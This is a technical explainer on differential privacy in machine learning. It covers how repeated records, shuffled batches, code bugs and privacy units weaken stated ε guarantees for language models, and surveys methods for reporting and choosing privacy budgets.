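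The guarantee in these experiments covers one email or one question-and-answer pair, but every secret appeared in more than one. Each Enron string appeared in between 24 and 925 emails. In the original TOFU data, an author's genre appeared in 3.65 records on average. The fourfold version added three paraphrases of every record, raising the average to about 15.

With δ = 0 and a single record, including the secret can raise a model's average score by at most 0.46 at ε = 1. For an even number of records k, the limit in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* works out to

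$$1 - e^{-k\varepsilon/2} .$$

Four records therefore allow an increase of 0.86 at ε = 1, and 15 records allow more than 0.99. Even a strict per-record guarantee would permit nearly complete memorisation of the genres in the enlarged TOFU data. The models that revealed 80% of the genres at ε = 8 did not violate their guarantee, because record-level DP does not protect a fact spread over 15 records.

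Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in an appendix. They say the choice of privacy unit matters less for their purpose because they study how much models differ at a fixed ε, not whether that ε protects anyone sufficiently. They add that Enron's emails are hard to divide by person, since one email can have many recipients and quote other senders.

The reply is fair about whether the spread exists, but the number of copies of each secret seems to affect how large the spread is. Hu and colleagues doubled the TOFU data in two ways, by paraphrasing every record and by adding 200 new authors. The two versions are the same size, but the one with new authors has half as many copies of each secret, and the models trained on it differed less from one another.

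No experiment in the paper measures the spread for secrets that appear only once. The formal guarantee limits that spread much more at a small ε than at a large one. For Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵, one record can raise the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most about 0.11 at ε = 1, and by about 0.60 at ε = 8. Two settings at ε = 8 could therefore still differ widely in how well they hide a single record, but whether they do in practice is unknown.

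### Do the models differ in their true epsilon?

Hu and colleagues offer two possible causes for the spread. One is that the accountant's ε may exceed the final models' true ε by different amounts, depending on training settings.

To test this, they fine-tuned all the weights of small GPT-2 models at ε = 4 and ε = 8, under seven settings with four runs each, and then audited the models. Their canaries ended in new tokens that appear nowhere else, and the audit compared the model's loss on canaries inside and outside the training data. The empirical epsilon varied between settings, but at ε = 8 its rank correlation with the ACR was −0.13, so models that appeared to leak more in the audit had not memorised more secrets.

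The mismatch is clearest when the learning rate changes. As the learning rate increased from 0.0005 to 0.001 and then 0.003, both the ACR and the VMR kept rising. But the empirical epsilon fell between 0.001 and 0.003, as the model's predictions on new emails got worse. Across the models, the empirical epsilon tended to be higher when predictions on new emails were better (a correlation of −0.71 with the loss on those emails), while the ACR was almost uncorrelated with that loss (−0.05). Audits based on loss may therefore partly measure how well a model has learned its task.

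The result is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Even if all 28 runs at ε = 8 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.13 would run from about −0.5 to 0.3. The audit may also have missed much of the true leakage, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The two measures also concern different things, since the canaries were built to stand out and the secrets were ordinary strings repeated across many emails.

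Changing only the learning rate may also affect memorisation and the true ε differently. If the loss is linear, the total change in the weights is the learning rate multiplied by a noisy sum of gradients. An attacker who knows the starting weights and the learning rate can recover that sum by division, so a higher learning rate gives the attacker no more information. But it moves the model further from its pre-trained state, which can make the model more likely to write out a secret when prompted. In a real network, the learning rate also changes later gradients, so it may affect the true ε too.

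### Privacy profiles that cross

The other proposed cause is that models with the same reported ε and δ can have different privacy profiles, the full lists of (ε, δ) pairs that they satisfy. Two very different algorithms show how far apart the profiles can be:

| ε | δ, noisy hospital count (μ = 1.67) | δ, full release in 1 of 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.00001 |
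| 8 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| above 8 | below 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The second algorithm publishes the whole dataset with probability 0.00001 and otherwise publishes nothing. Both algorithms satisfy (8, 0.00001)-DP, and their profiles cross at that point. But the noisy count gives an attacker useful evidence in most runs, though never certainty, while the second algorithm almost always reveals nothing.

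Runs of DP-SGD differ in the same way, though much less. Hu and colleagues calculated profiles for runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps. All three used the same sampling rate, with noise multipliers of 0.80, 0.96 and 1.43 chosen to give ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The longest run had the lowest ε at a smaller δ and the highest at a larger δ. This is probably because a record enters fewer batches in a short run, but each batch leaks more about it because there is less noise. The short run's leakage would then be concentrated in rare outcomes, while the long run would leak more in ordinary ones.

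Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, compare two such algorithms by the attacker's error rate. For every prior probability that the target is a member, they compute the lowest error rate any attacker could reach against each algorithm. The Δ-divergence is the largest drop in that rate, across all priors, when switching from the first algorithm to the second. If the best attacker at some prior would be wrong 30% of the time against the first and 18% against the second, and no other prior gives a larger drop, the Δ-divergence is 0.12.

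Kaissis and colleagues started from a DP-SGD run with a sampling rate of 1%, 500 steps and a noise multiplier of 0.54. They compared it with runs that used sampling rates from 4% to 90% and up to 1,500 steps, adding noise so that every run satisfied ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Δ-divergence reached about 0.12. It grew with the sampling rate and the number of steps, and was more sensitive to the sampling rate. A developer who enlarges the batch to fill the available memory can therefore weaken the model's protection, even after adding enough noise to keep the reported ε and δ the same.

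The difference also affects attacks that try to reconstruct a training record. In a similar series of runs at ε = 4, the upper bound on such an attack's success rose almost linearly with the Δ-divergence and was 15% higher at a divergence of 0.12. Earlier research found that real attacks nearly reach these bounds.

More noise at the same ε doesn't always improve accuracy either. Kaissis and colleagues re-examined a set of CIFAR-10 models, all with ε = 8, whose accuracy peaked at a noise multiplier of 3. Above 3, longer and noisier runs were less accurate and more exposed by this measure.

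Crossing profiles fit part of what Hu and colleagues observed, because larger batches and more steps also increased memorisation. They can't explain the effect of the learning rate, since two runs that differ only in learning rate have the same calculated profile. It is harder to compare the 0.12 difference in the attacker's error rate with the observed range, which ran from little knowledge of the genres to more than 80%. The difference looks small beside that range, but it applies to a single record, and repetition could magnify it.

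### Reporting μ or the whole profile

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, as the main figure instead of ε at a fixed δ. Values of μ can be compared across datasets, even when developers would have chosen a different δ for each.

They also suggest checking how much information μ loses. They measure this with the Δ-divergence between the algorithm's true trade-off curve and the Gaussian curve for the reported μ, which they call the regret. They treat μ as a practically complete description if the regret is below 0.01. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with μ = 1.57, the regret was about 0.001. Describing the same model by ε and δ alone gave a regret of 0.217.

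When the fit is poor, they recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the full profile, alongside the usual ε. Fine-tuning may often require this, because their rule of thumb for a good fit calls for at least 400 steps, and none of the Llama-2 runs by Hu and colleagues had more than 256. Some other private algorithms have no known Gaussian guarantee that describes them well.

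Terada, Ito and colleagues object in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) that μ isn't on the familiar scale of ε. They also show that μ can mislead when the noise isn't Gaussian. For Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance, converting both guarantees to μ can rank the two algorithms in the opposite order from their true TPR limits at a given FPR.

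They instead propose choosing an FPR and reporting the ε that would give the same TPR limit if δ were zero. The noisy hospital count has a TPR limit of about 25% at 1% FPR, a ratio of 25, so its equivalent ε is ln 25, or about 3.2. At 10% FPR, the equivalent ε is 1.9. Both values describe what an attacker could achieve and are far below the reported 8. For the 2020 US census redistricting data, with a published ε of 19.61, the equivalent values are 4.25 at 1% FPR and 3.18 at 10%.

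Because the μ scale is unfamiliar, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) translates values of ε with δ = 0 into values of μ by matching the success of a worst-case membership attack.

All of these formats describe the guarantee more accurately than a single (ε, δ) pair, and reporting the profile would reveal the differences that Kaissis and colleagues found. None of them includes the learning rate, which had the largest effect per doubling in Hu and colleagues' regressions. Two models trained with the same noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps have the same μ and profile, even if one reproduces its training data far more readily. Where the risks are well defined, Hu and colleagues recommend setting limits on both the formal guarantee and the measured memorisation, and tuning the model to stay within both limits.

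## When the stated epsilon is wrong or covers less than it seems to

A calculated ε holds only if the training run follows the assumptions behind the calculation. Some runs don't, so their guarantees are weaker than the published ε implies. In other cases ε is correct, but the guarantee covers a single record when readers care about a person, or covers one stage of training when the secret data was used in another.

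### Shuffled batches

Privacy accountants usually assume Poisson sampling, where the first step of DP-SGD draws each record independently. Most training software instead shuffles the records, cuts the list into batches of equal size, and reshuffles for the next pass. Shuffling is faster because reading random records from a large dataset is slow and modern hardware works best with batches of one fixed size. Abadi and colleagues mentioned in 2016 that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Ten years later, Modi and colleagues report that many large-scale implementations still shuffle.

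Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much the mismatch can affect ε. For one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but at least 10.994 with shuffling. Taking the records in a fixed order known to the attacker gives about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy in this case. At a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

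The gap arises because the other records can reveal which batch held the target. Suppose every other record contributes −1 to the sum and the target contributes +1. In the neighbouring dataset, a blank record that contributes 0 replaces the target. With batches of 100, every batch sums to −100 except one, which sums to −98 with the target or −99 with the blank. If the noise pushes that batch's sum far above the rest, the attacker can identify the batch and only has to tell −98 from −99. At a noise multiplier of 0.5, these sums are two standard deviations apart, so μ = 2, which corresponds to an ε of 11.0, the same as with no shuffle.

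Under Poisson sampling, knowing which batches contain the other records doesn't help the attacker locate the target. The attacker has to allow for a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the target wasn't in the suspicious batch. A likelihood ratio of $e^{11}$, about 60,000, then shrinks to roughly 1 + 60,000/10,000 = 7, and ln 7 is about 1.9.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, checked whether the gap matters at settings that researchers really use. They took 101 combinations of noise, batch count and training length from two papers on private image and language models. One paper stated that it shuffled and reported Poisson values, and the other's code used a data loader that shuffles by default. About two thirds of the combinations leaked substantially more than the stated ε allows. These are the largest gaps for each dataset:

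| Dataset | Stated ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The audits attacked a simplified algorithm rather than the published models. The algorithm adds up numbers, all of which the attacker chose, with the same noise and batch schedule as the models. The team also audited real networks trained on photographs of clothes, in batches of 100, at a stated ε of 1. An attacker who could insert the target's gradient and one more gradient in every other batch measured an ε of 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the same attacker measured 0.96. An attacker who could insert only the target's gradient measured less than the stated value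 at every setting tested.

The published values are therefore wrong as guarantees, but the audits give no evidence that ordinary records in shuffled runs are badly exposed. The error doesn't always make privacy look stronger than it is. Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling when ε is large enough.

Careless shuffling makes the problem worse. At a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.09 when the software fully shuffled 10,000 records and 0.29 when it shuffled only within blocks of 1,000. They measured 1.00 when it formed the batches first and then shuffled their order. They also searched public code for non-private training, and 2.6% of the files they found used this last method.

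Developers can avoid the mismatch by using the same sampling method in training as in the privacy accounting. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier analysis to several passes over the data and described how to do Poisson sampling on large datasets with massively parallel computation.

### Dividing by the batch size

A less obvious mismatch comes from the last step of DP-SGD, which divides the noisy sum by the batch size. The standard analysis leaves this step out, treating it as a computation on a private output, which can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the division does use it, because the expected batch size is the sampling rate q times the number of records, which differs between neighbouring datasets.

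Dividing by 4 records instead of 5 makes the noise in every weight 25% wider. One weight gives a poor estimate of the spread, but a network with 26,010 weights gives 26,010 measurements, enough to estimate it to within about 0.4%. The privacy loss therefore grows with the size of the model, and the standard analysis does not account for this.

Wang and colleagues audited a single training step of four published methods, using two datasets of 4 and 5 records. All four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Three use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training. Recent versions of Opacus divide by the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number.

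Rounding usually removes the problem, because both datasets give the same whole number. When they don't, it makes the problem much larger. For a network with d weights, and ignoring the gradients themselves, a difference of one part in K in the divisor adds a μ of roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{K}$$

per step. Wang and colleagues consider datasets of 140,199 and 140,200 records, a sampling rate of 0.005, 200 steps and a network with about 1.5 million weights. Without rounding, K is the number of records. The formula gives about 0.012 per step and 0.17 over the whole run, which would allow a TPR of only 1.6% at 1% FPR. With rounding, the divisor changes from 700 to 701, so K is 700, and μ is about 2.5 per step and 35 overall. That is no protection at all, although at this sampling rate it affects only one dataset size in every 200.

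Nobody has measured leakage on this scale. Wang and colleagues' results for large datasets are theoretical, and mostly show that the guarantee the team can prove is weaker than the claimed one. They report that an earlier audit of Opacus measured an ε of about 2.5 against a stated 1.2 on small datasets, but found close agreement on large ones. That audit used outputs with few dimensions, where the spread of the noise is hard to estimate, so its close agreement on large datasets is compatible with the theoretical results.

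The division also reveals only the number of records. An attacker can use it to learn about a person only if they already know the dataset's size to within one record. If the size is public and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, both have the same expected batch size and the problem disappears. Developers who want to keep the add-or-remove guarantee can divide by a constant chosen without looking at the data, or use the Opacus setting that skips the division.

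### Errors in the code

Some published values of ε are wrong because of ordinary programming errors. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a training method called backpropagation clipping. The method's published code reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at a stated ε of 0.21, which was about 30 times better privacy than the state of the art.

They added one mislabelled digit to the training set, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. The loss on that digit fell below a chosen threshold in 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. From those counts, ε is almost certainly above 2.79. Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the stated value with 99% confidence.

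The code added too little noise by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. It averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each record's signal by 4,096, and then clipped the signal. The clipped signal could still be as large as the clipping limit, but the code calibrated the noise as though the signal were 4,096 times smaller. Correcting the noise made the model much less accurate. The audit's 2.79 is only a lower bound on ε, and with so little noise the true value could be far higher.

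Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic search for such errors, which found 13 violations in 12 open-source privacy libraries. Their tool runs the code on two neighbouring datasets with identical random numbers. It checks whether any step's output changes by more than the code assumes, or changes at all when it shouldn't depend on the data. Unlike an attack on the finished model, this shows which line is at fault, and it needs far fewer runs.

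### Tuning on the private data

An accountant calculates the ε of one training run, but developers rarely train only once. Suppose a developer trains 25 models on the same records, each at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ but with a different learning rate, then publishes the most accurate model and reports ε = 1.

Each run has a μ of about 0.27. Publishing all 25 models would multiply that by √25, giving a μ of 1.35 and an ε of about 6.2. Publishing only one model reveals less, possibly much less. But the choice of which model to publish depended on all 25 runs, and an ε of 1 doesn't cover it. For instance, if an unusual record tends to make training fail at high learning rates, a low published learning rate is weak evidence that the record was in the training data.

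The records used to compare the models can leak too. If the developer ranks the models by accuracy on private held-out records, no noise protects those records. Tuning on public data avoids both problems. Otherwise, the developer has to count every run in the privacy budget and add noise to the comparison.

Choosing the best point to stop training within a single run adds no privacy loss if the developer uses public data to choose, because the standard ε already covers every intermediate model.

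### From one record to one person

Even a correct ε usually protects one record, and a person may have many. The guarantee for a group of k records follows from applying the definition k times. Let D₀ be the full dataset, and remove the person's records one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. For any set S of outputs, let $p_i$ be the probability that the algorithm's output falls in S when it runs on the dataset with i records removed. Each step costs a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and an extra δ:

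$$p_0 \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} p_1 + \delta \;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon} p_2 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

Continuing to D_k gives

$$p_0 \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon} p_k \;+\; \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

For eight records at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the new ε is 8. The multiplier on δ is 2,980/1.718, or about 1,734, so the new δ is about 0.017, far above the level practitioners accept. For Gaussian noise, μ grows by a factor of k, because k records can shift the result k times as far. The table compares the limits from the two calculations.

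| Records | ε | δ | TPR limit at 1% FPR from the pair | Best TPR at 1% FPR, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00004 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0003 | 55% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.017 | 99.97% | 43% |

The Gaussian column is less alarming, but a guarantee that is strict for one record still becomes weak for a person with eight. Keeping δ at 10⁻⁵ for all eight records together would raise ε to about 11.

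Developers can make the person the privacy unit instead. Each batch then samples people, and the algorithm combines each person's gradients into one update before clipping it. Someone with 800 records can then shift the sum no more than someone with one record can. This usually takes more noise for the same ε, because a dataset contains fewer people than records and each person enters a larger share of the batches. Developers also need to know which person each record belongs to, which is difficult for data such as the Enron emails.

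Published guarantees for language models often protect a unit smaller than one person's data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports that VaultGemma, a Google language model trained from scratch with DP, has a guarantee for each training sequence. A long document can fill several sequences, and facts about one person can appear in many documents. The ε limits what the model reveals about any one sequence, but the limit for a person gets weaker with each additional sequence that contains facts about them.

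### How repetition affects extraction

Noor and colleagues measured how often a secret must appear in the training data before a model outputs it. They fine-tuned four language models with one to two billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared 1 to 50 times. The attacker prompted a model with the text just before a secret in the training data and checked whether the output contained the secret.

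Without privacy protection, extraction rose steeply with repetition, though at higher repetition counts for Gemma-3 than for Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, 46.9% of the secrets that appeared five times were extracted, and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. In Gemma-3, extraction reached 7.7% at 20 repetitions and 61.7% at 50. The groups contained different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also repeated the same 50 secrets different numbers of times in Gemma-2. Extraction rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

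Clipping gradients without adding noise delayed extraction in some models but didn't prevent it. When secrets appeared 50 times, the attack extracted all of them from Llama-3.2, and it extracted more from Gemma-3 than it had without clipping. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the attack failed in all 9,600 attempts, even for secrets that appeared 50 times. It also failed at ε = 3 and ε = 8, so this is another case in which raising ε made no measurable difference.

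The formal guarantee can't explain these failures, because two copies of a secret raise ε from 5 to 10, and 50 copies raise it to 250. Part of the explanation is that the private models learned less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 64% with clipping alone to 32%, which is about chance. Gemma-2 is better evidence because it leaked nothing while still reaching 74% accuracy, compared with 86% with clipping alone.

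Other attacks or training settings could give a different result, so a developer can't assume that 50 copies are safe at ε = 5. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues trained at ε = 8 revealed most of the repeated genres, although a genre is much easier to produce than an exact phone number. Noor and colleagues used a single learning rate for the main comparison, so their results don't show whether a higher one would increase extraction. If a secret has no reason to appear 50 times, removing the duplicates before training restores the protection that ε describes.

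### Data outside the private step

Most private language models start from a model that someone else trained without DP. The fine-tuning guarantee compares two runs that start from the same pretrained weights, one with the record in the fine-tuning data and one without. If the pretraining data also contained the record, both runs start from weights that may already reveal it, and the fine-tuning ε does not limit that leakage.

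*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* shows that a language model can still leak its pretraining data after private fine-tuning. The study used Pythia 1B, which was pretrained on a public text collection called the Pile. After most kinds of private fine-tuning, the model could still reproduce more than 460 of the pretraining passages tested. Only prefix tuning, which trains a short set of added inputs, noticeably reduced the number, to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

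The benchmark also tested whether fine-tuning data leaks more when it merely resembles the pretraining data. The similar datasets were books, computer code and emails of the kinds found in the Pile. The dissimilar ones were chat conversations and German Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average AUC of RMIA for four ways of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | Dissimilar, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 8 | Dissimilar, ε = 0.1 | Similar, ε = 0.1 |
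|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The benchmark's conclusion is that data similar to the pretraining data is at greater risk, even when none of it appeared in pretraining. At ε = 8, the AUC was 0.76 for books in the pretraining data and 0.77 for unseen books from the same collection. But the average difference between similar and dissimilar data is small and comes mostly from prefix tuning. It reverses when only the last layer is trained.

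The results at ε = 0.1 raise a more serious doubt. With a tiny δ, the two limits on TPR at that ε cap the average AUC at 0.525. All but one of the averages exceed that, and one individual result reaches 0.80. Either the training didn't achieve its stated ε, or the attack detected something other than the effect of training on a record. For example, the members and non-members may have differed in some other way, or the attack may have exploited differences between the target and the single shadow model it used for comparison. Until somebody finds the cause, these figures are weak evidence about how much similarity to pretraining data matters.

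Developers can also deliberately leave part of each record outside the private step. A hospital might treat patients' ages and postcodes as public and add noise only when the model learns from their diagnoses. An ε of 1 then limits what the model reveals about a diagnosis, given everything else in the record. It does not limit what the model reveals about the age or postcode, or about whether the patient was in the data. If an age and postcode together identify someone, the model may reveal that the person was a patient, and this would not break the guarantee.

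### Facts that follow from population patterns

DP is not designed to hide population patterns, such as the link between smoking and cancer in the earlier example. Suppose a factory surveys its 10,000 workers and 9,000 report hearing loss. It publishes the count with Laplace noise at ε = 1, which typically changes the number by one or two. Anyone who sees the count can conclude that a particular worker has about a 90% chance of hearing loss, even if they would have guessed 10% before.

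An insurer could use the published count to charge all of the factory's workers more, including those who refused to take part. The guarantee would still hold, because leaving out one worker's answer would have changed the count by at most one and led to the same conclusion. A smaller ε would not prevent this harm. Preventing it takes a rule about what insurers may do, or a decision not to publish the count.

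A useful release can't hide such patterns, as the group calculation shows. A guarantee of ε = 1 for one worker becomes ε = 9,000 for the 9,000 workers who reported a loss, which is too weak to prevent the release from revealing what they have in common. Adding enough noise to hide that as well would make the published count almost pure noise.

Protection weakens gradually as more people share a fact, with no sharp boundary between one person and a whole workforce. If each person's ε is 1, a hereditary disease recorded for eight members of a family has an ε of 8, so a model may reveal that the disease runs in the family while protecting each relative's own record. The same calculation applies to a phone number that appears in 50 emails. The protection DP gives a repeated fact depends on how many privacy units contain it, regardless of whether the fact is a medical discovery or somebody's secret.

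## Choosing a privacy budget

A developer who has done the privacy accounting correctly and chosen a privacy unit still has to decide how large ε may be. One common shortcut is to accept a large ε because every attack on the model failed. Another is to reject any ε much above 1 because the formal guarantee is too weak.

### Accepting a large ε because attacks failed

Suppose a developer trains a model at ε = 1,000, runs several strong attacks and finds that none of them beats chance. It follows that the model is safe only if four other claims are true:

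- No later attack will do much better than the ones the developer ran.
- The average result also describes the most exposed people.
- The result holds for the settings and data behind the model that the developer releases.
- The test measures the harm that people in the data would suffer.

Later attacks often find much more leakage. Agrawal and colleagues compared one-run audits and found that newer analysis doubled the measured ε of the same training procedure. Cyffers doubts that privacy measurements based only on known attacks will stay valid as machine learning changes. The risk also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it when somebody publishes a better attack, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. At ε = 1,000, the formal guarantee puts no useful limit on what a better attack could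 find.

The claim about exposed people is easier to check, and it is often false. For the model with the largest ε that Aerni and colleagues tested, the TPR was 4.8% on random photographs and 63.2% on canaries. Lowy and colleagues suggest that analysts who know their records are all similar can use a larger ε and should aim for a practical membership privacy parameter of about 0.1. That advice suits readings from identical machines better than medical notes, where a rare disease makes a record stand out.

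Developers can avoid relying on the third claim by testing the exact model they plan to release instead of citing a result for a different one. Hu and colleagues found that some models at ε = 8 revealed most of the repeated facts in their training data while others revealed few, so a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

Most tests measure membership inference, which isn't always the harm that matters. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, point out that membership is irrelevant for a national census, because everyone knows every resident is in it. The harm would come from revealing a resident's answers.

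Some harms don't depend on the training records. *Robust Privacy* gives the example of a health app that recommends insulin. Someone who sees the recommendation and knows the user's age and height can narrow down the user's body mass index, even if the model wasn't trained on that user's data. The paper also tests an attack that refines a synthetic face until it resembles the people in a chosen class. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on an undefended model. DP-SGD reduced this to about 21% only when the model's accuracy fell to 61.7%. Smoothing the model's predictions reduced it to 21% with an accuracy of 98.4%.

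Failed attacks are evidence only that the model resists those attacks on the records tested. A developer can reasonably require that attacks fail before releasing a model, but their failure doesn't justify a larger ε.

### Rejecting any ε above 1

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue the opposite. Only ε = 0 hides a record perfectly, and the guarantee weakens as ε grows. They note that the inventors of DP consider values up to 1 "safe", but argue that such values ruin most data releases. Many organisations therefore use much larger budgets, sometimes above 50, at which the guarantee is "mostly void". Those organisations have to measure the risk afterwards, even though the main attraction of a formal guarantee was avoiding that work.

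The argument is sound above an ε of about 30, where even the Gaussian limit on the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is close to 100%. But ε = 1 is not a threshold, and how much leakage a larger ε permits depends on what the attacker could guess without the release.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove a limit that covers identifying a person, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. It has the same form as the limit on TPR, with the attacker's chance of success without the release in place of the FPR. For Gaussian noise,

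$$\text{chance of success} \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{chance without the release}) + \mu\right).$$

The table applies this formula at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Chance without the release | Limit at ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 25% |
| 20% | 28% | 37% | 53% | 80% |

At ε = 8, an attacker guessing a fact with a prior chance of 0.01% would be wrong at least 98% of the time, but the same budget gives little protection for a fact with a prior chance of 20%.

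Kulynych and colleagues apply their limit to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the standard analysis, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points, but their analysis limits the rise to 52 points. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, their limit is below 0.001 points.

That last figure depends on how success is defined. Someone who always answers "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so even publishing all the data could add only 0.01 percentage points. If success instead means guessing a value that had a 0.01% chance of being right, Gaussian noise with the same 52-point maximum allows a success rate of about 1%, a hundredfold increase. The paper warns that an organisation can make a release look safer by choosing an unrealistically low starting chance.

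Cyffers defends moderately large budgets with a survey in which people choose one of 3,790 emoji. The survey records the true answer 75% of the time and a random wrong emoji otherwise, which gives an ε of about 9.3. The coin-toss survey for yes-or-no questions also records the truth 75% of the time, but its ε is only 1.1. Respondents can deny their recorded answer equally well in both surveys. But the comparison favours the larger ε too much, because an attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 75% in the yes-or-no survey and from 0.03% to 75% in the emoji survey.

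The complaint about usefulness is partly justified. According to Cyffers, the best private classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reaches 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with about 90% without privacy. Models in the NIST contest also retained little accuracy at ε = 10. Simple statistics lose much less accuracy, and a published count at ε = 1 is typically off by one or two.

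Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer a version of k-anonymity, which caps at 1/k the chance of correctly linking a released record to a person. They concede that two such releases about overlapping groups can expose somebody completely. The method is designed for publishing tables of records, so it offers no direct way to protect a network's weights. Organisations that check the risk of a large ε by attacking the release rely on the same four claims as the developer who trusts failed attacks.

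### Budgets from acceptable odds

Several methods start from a tolerable harm and work back to ε. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, ask an organisation to choose B, the largest factor by which its release may multiply an attacker's odds of being right about a participant's sensitive value. The budget is then

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln B .$$

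The formula contains a half because the attacker compares two versions of the participant, such as ill and healthy. Under the add-or-remove definition, the probability of any output with either version is within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of its probability without the participant. The output's probabilities under the two versions can therefore differ by a factor of up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and setting this factor equal to B gives the formula.

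Their example is a study of Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, with 1,095 participants. About half of them had the disease, compared with 0.125% of the population. An attacker who knows only that someone took part would estimate a 50% chance that the person has the disease. If the organisation lets the odds double, B is 2 and ε is 0.347, and the attacker's estimate can rise from 50% to at most 67%. To publish how many participants carry a certain gene variant, the organisation would add Laplace noise of scale 2.9, so the count would typically be off by about three people.

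The organisation can also vary B with what the attacker already believes. In Pathiraja and Reiter's example, an attacker who knows how the study recruited people would raise their estimate of someone's odds of disease about 800-fold on learning that the person took part. Because this attacker is already largely convinced, the organisation allows a further factor of 5, which gives ε = 0.805. For an attacker who sees no link between taking part and being ill, it allows only a factor of 2, which gives ε = 0.347. The organisation can't know which attacker it will face, so it uses the smaller budget.

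The 800-fold increase comes from knowing that a person took part, which this method does not hide. The method also assumes that one person's illness reveals nothing about the other participants, which is doubtful if relatives take part. Because it requires δ = 0, it suits published statistics better than it suits DP-SGD.

### Budgets from an acceptable attack rate

*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to set the noise without choosing ε. The developer picks a low false-positive rate and the highest true-positive rate they would accept at that rate. A program then calculates the trade-off curve for a trial noise multiplier, checks it against the target, and repeats until it finds the least noise that meets the target. This takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps.

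Suppose the target is a TPR of at most 10% at 1% FPR. If the developer uses only the (ε, δ) inequality, ε can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. The full curve for Gaussian noise allows μ = 1.05, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both choices meet the target, but the second needs only about half as much noise. When Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews, using the full curve raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points at the same limit on attack success.

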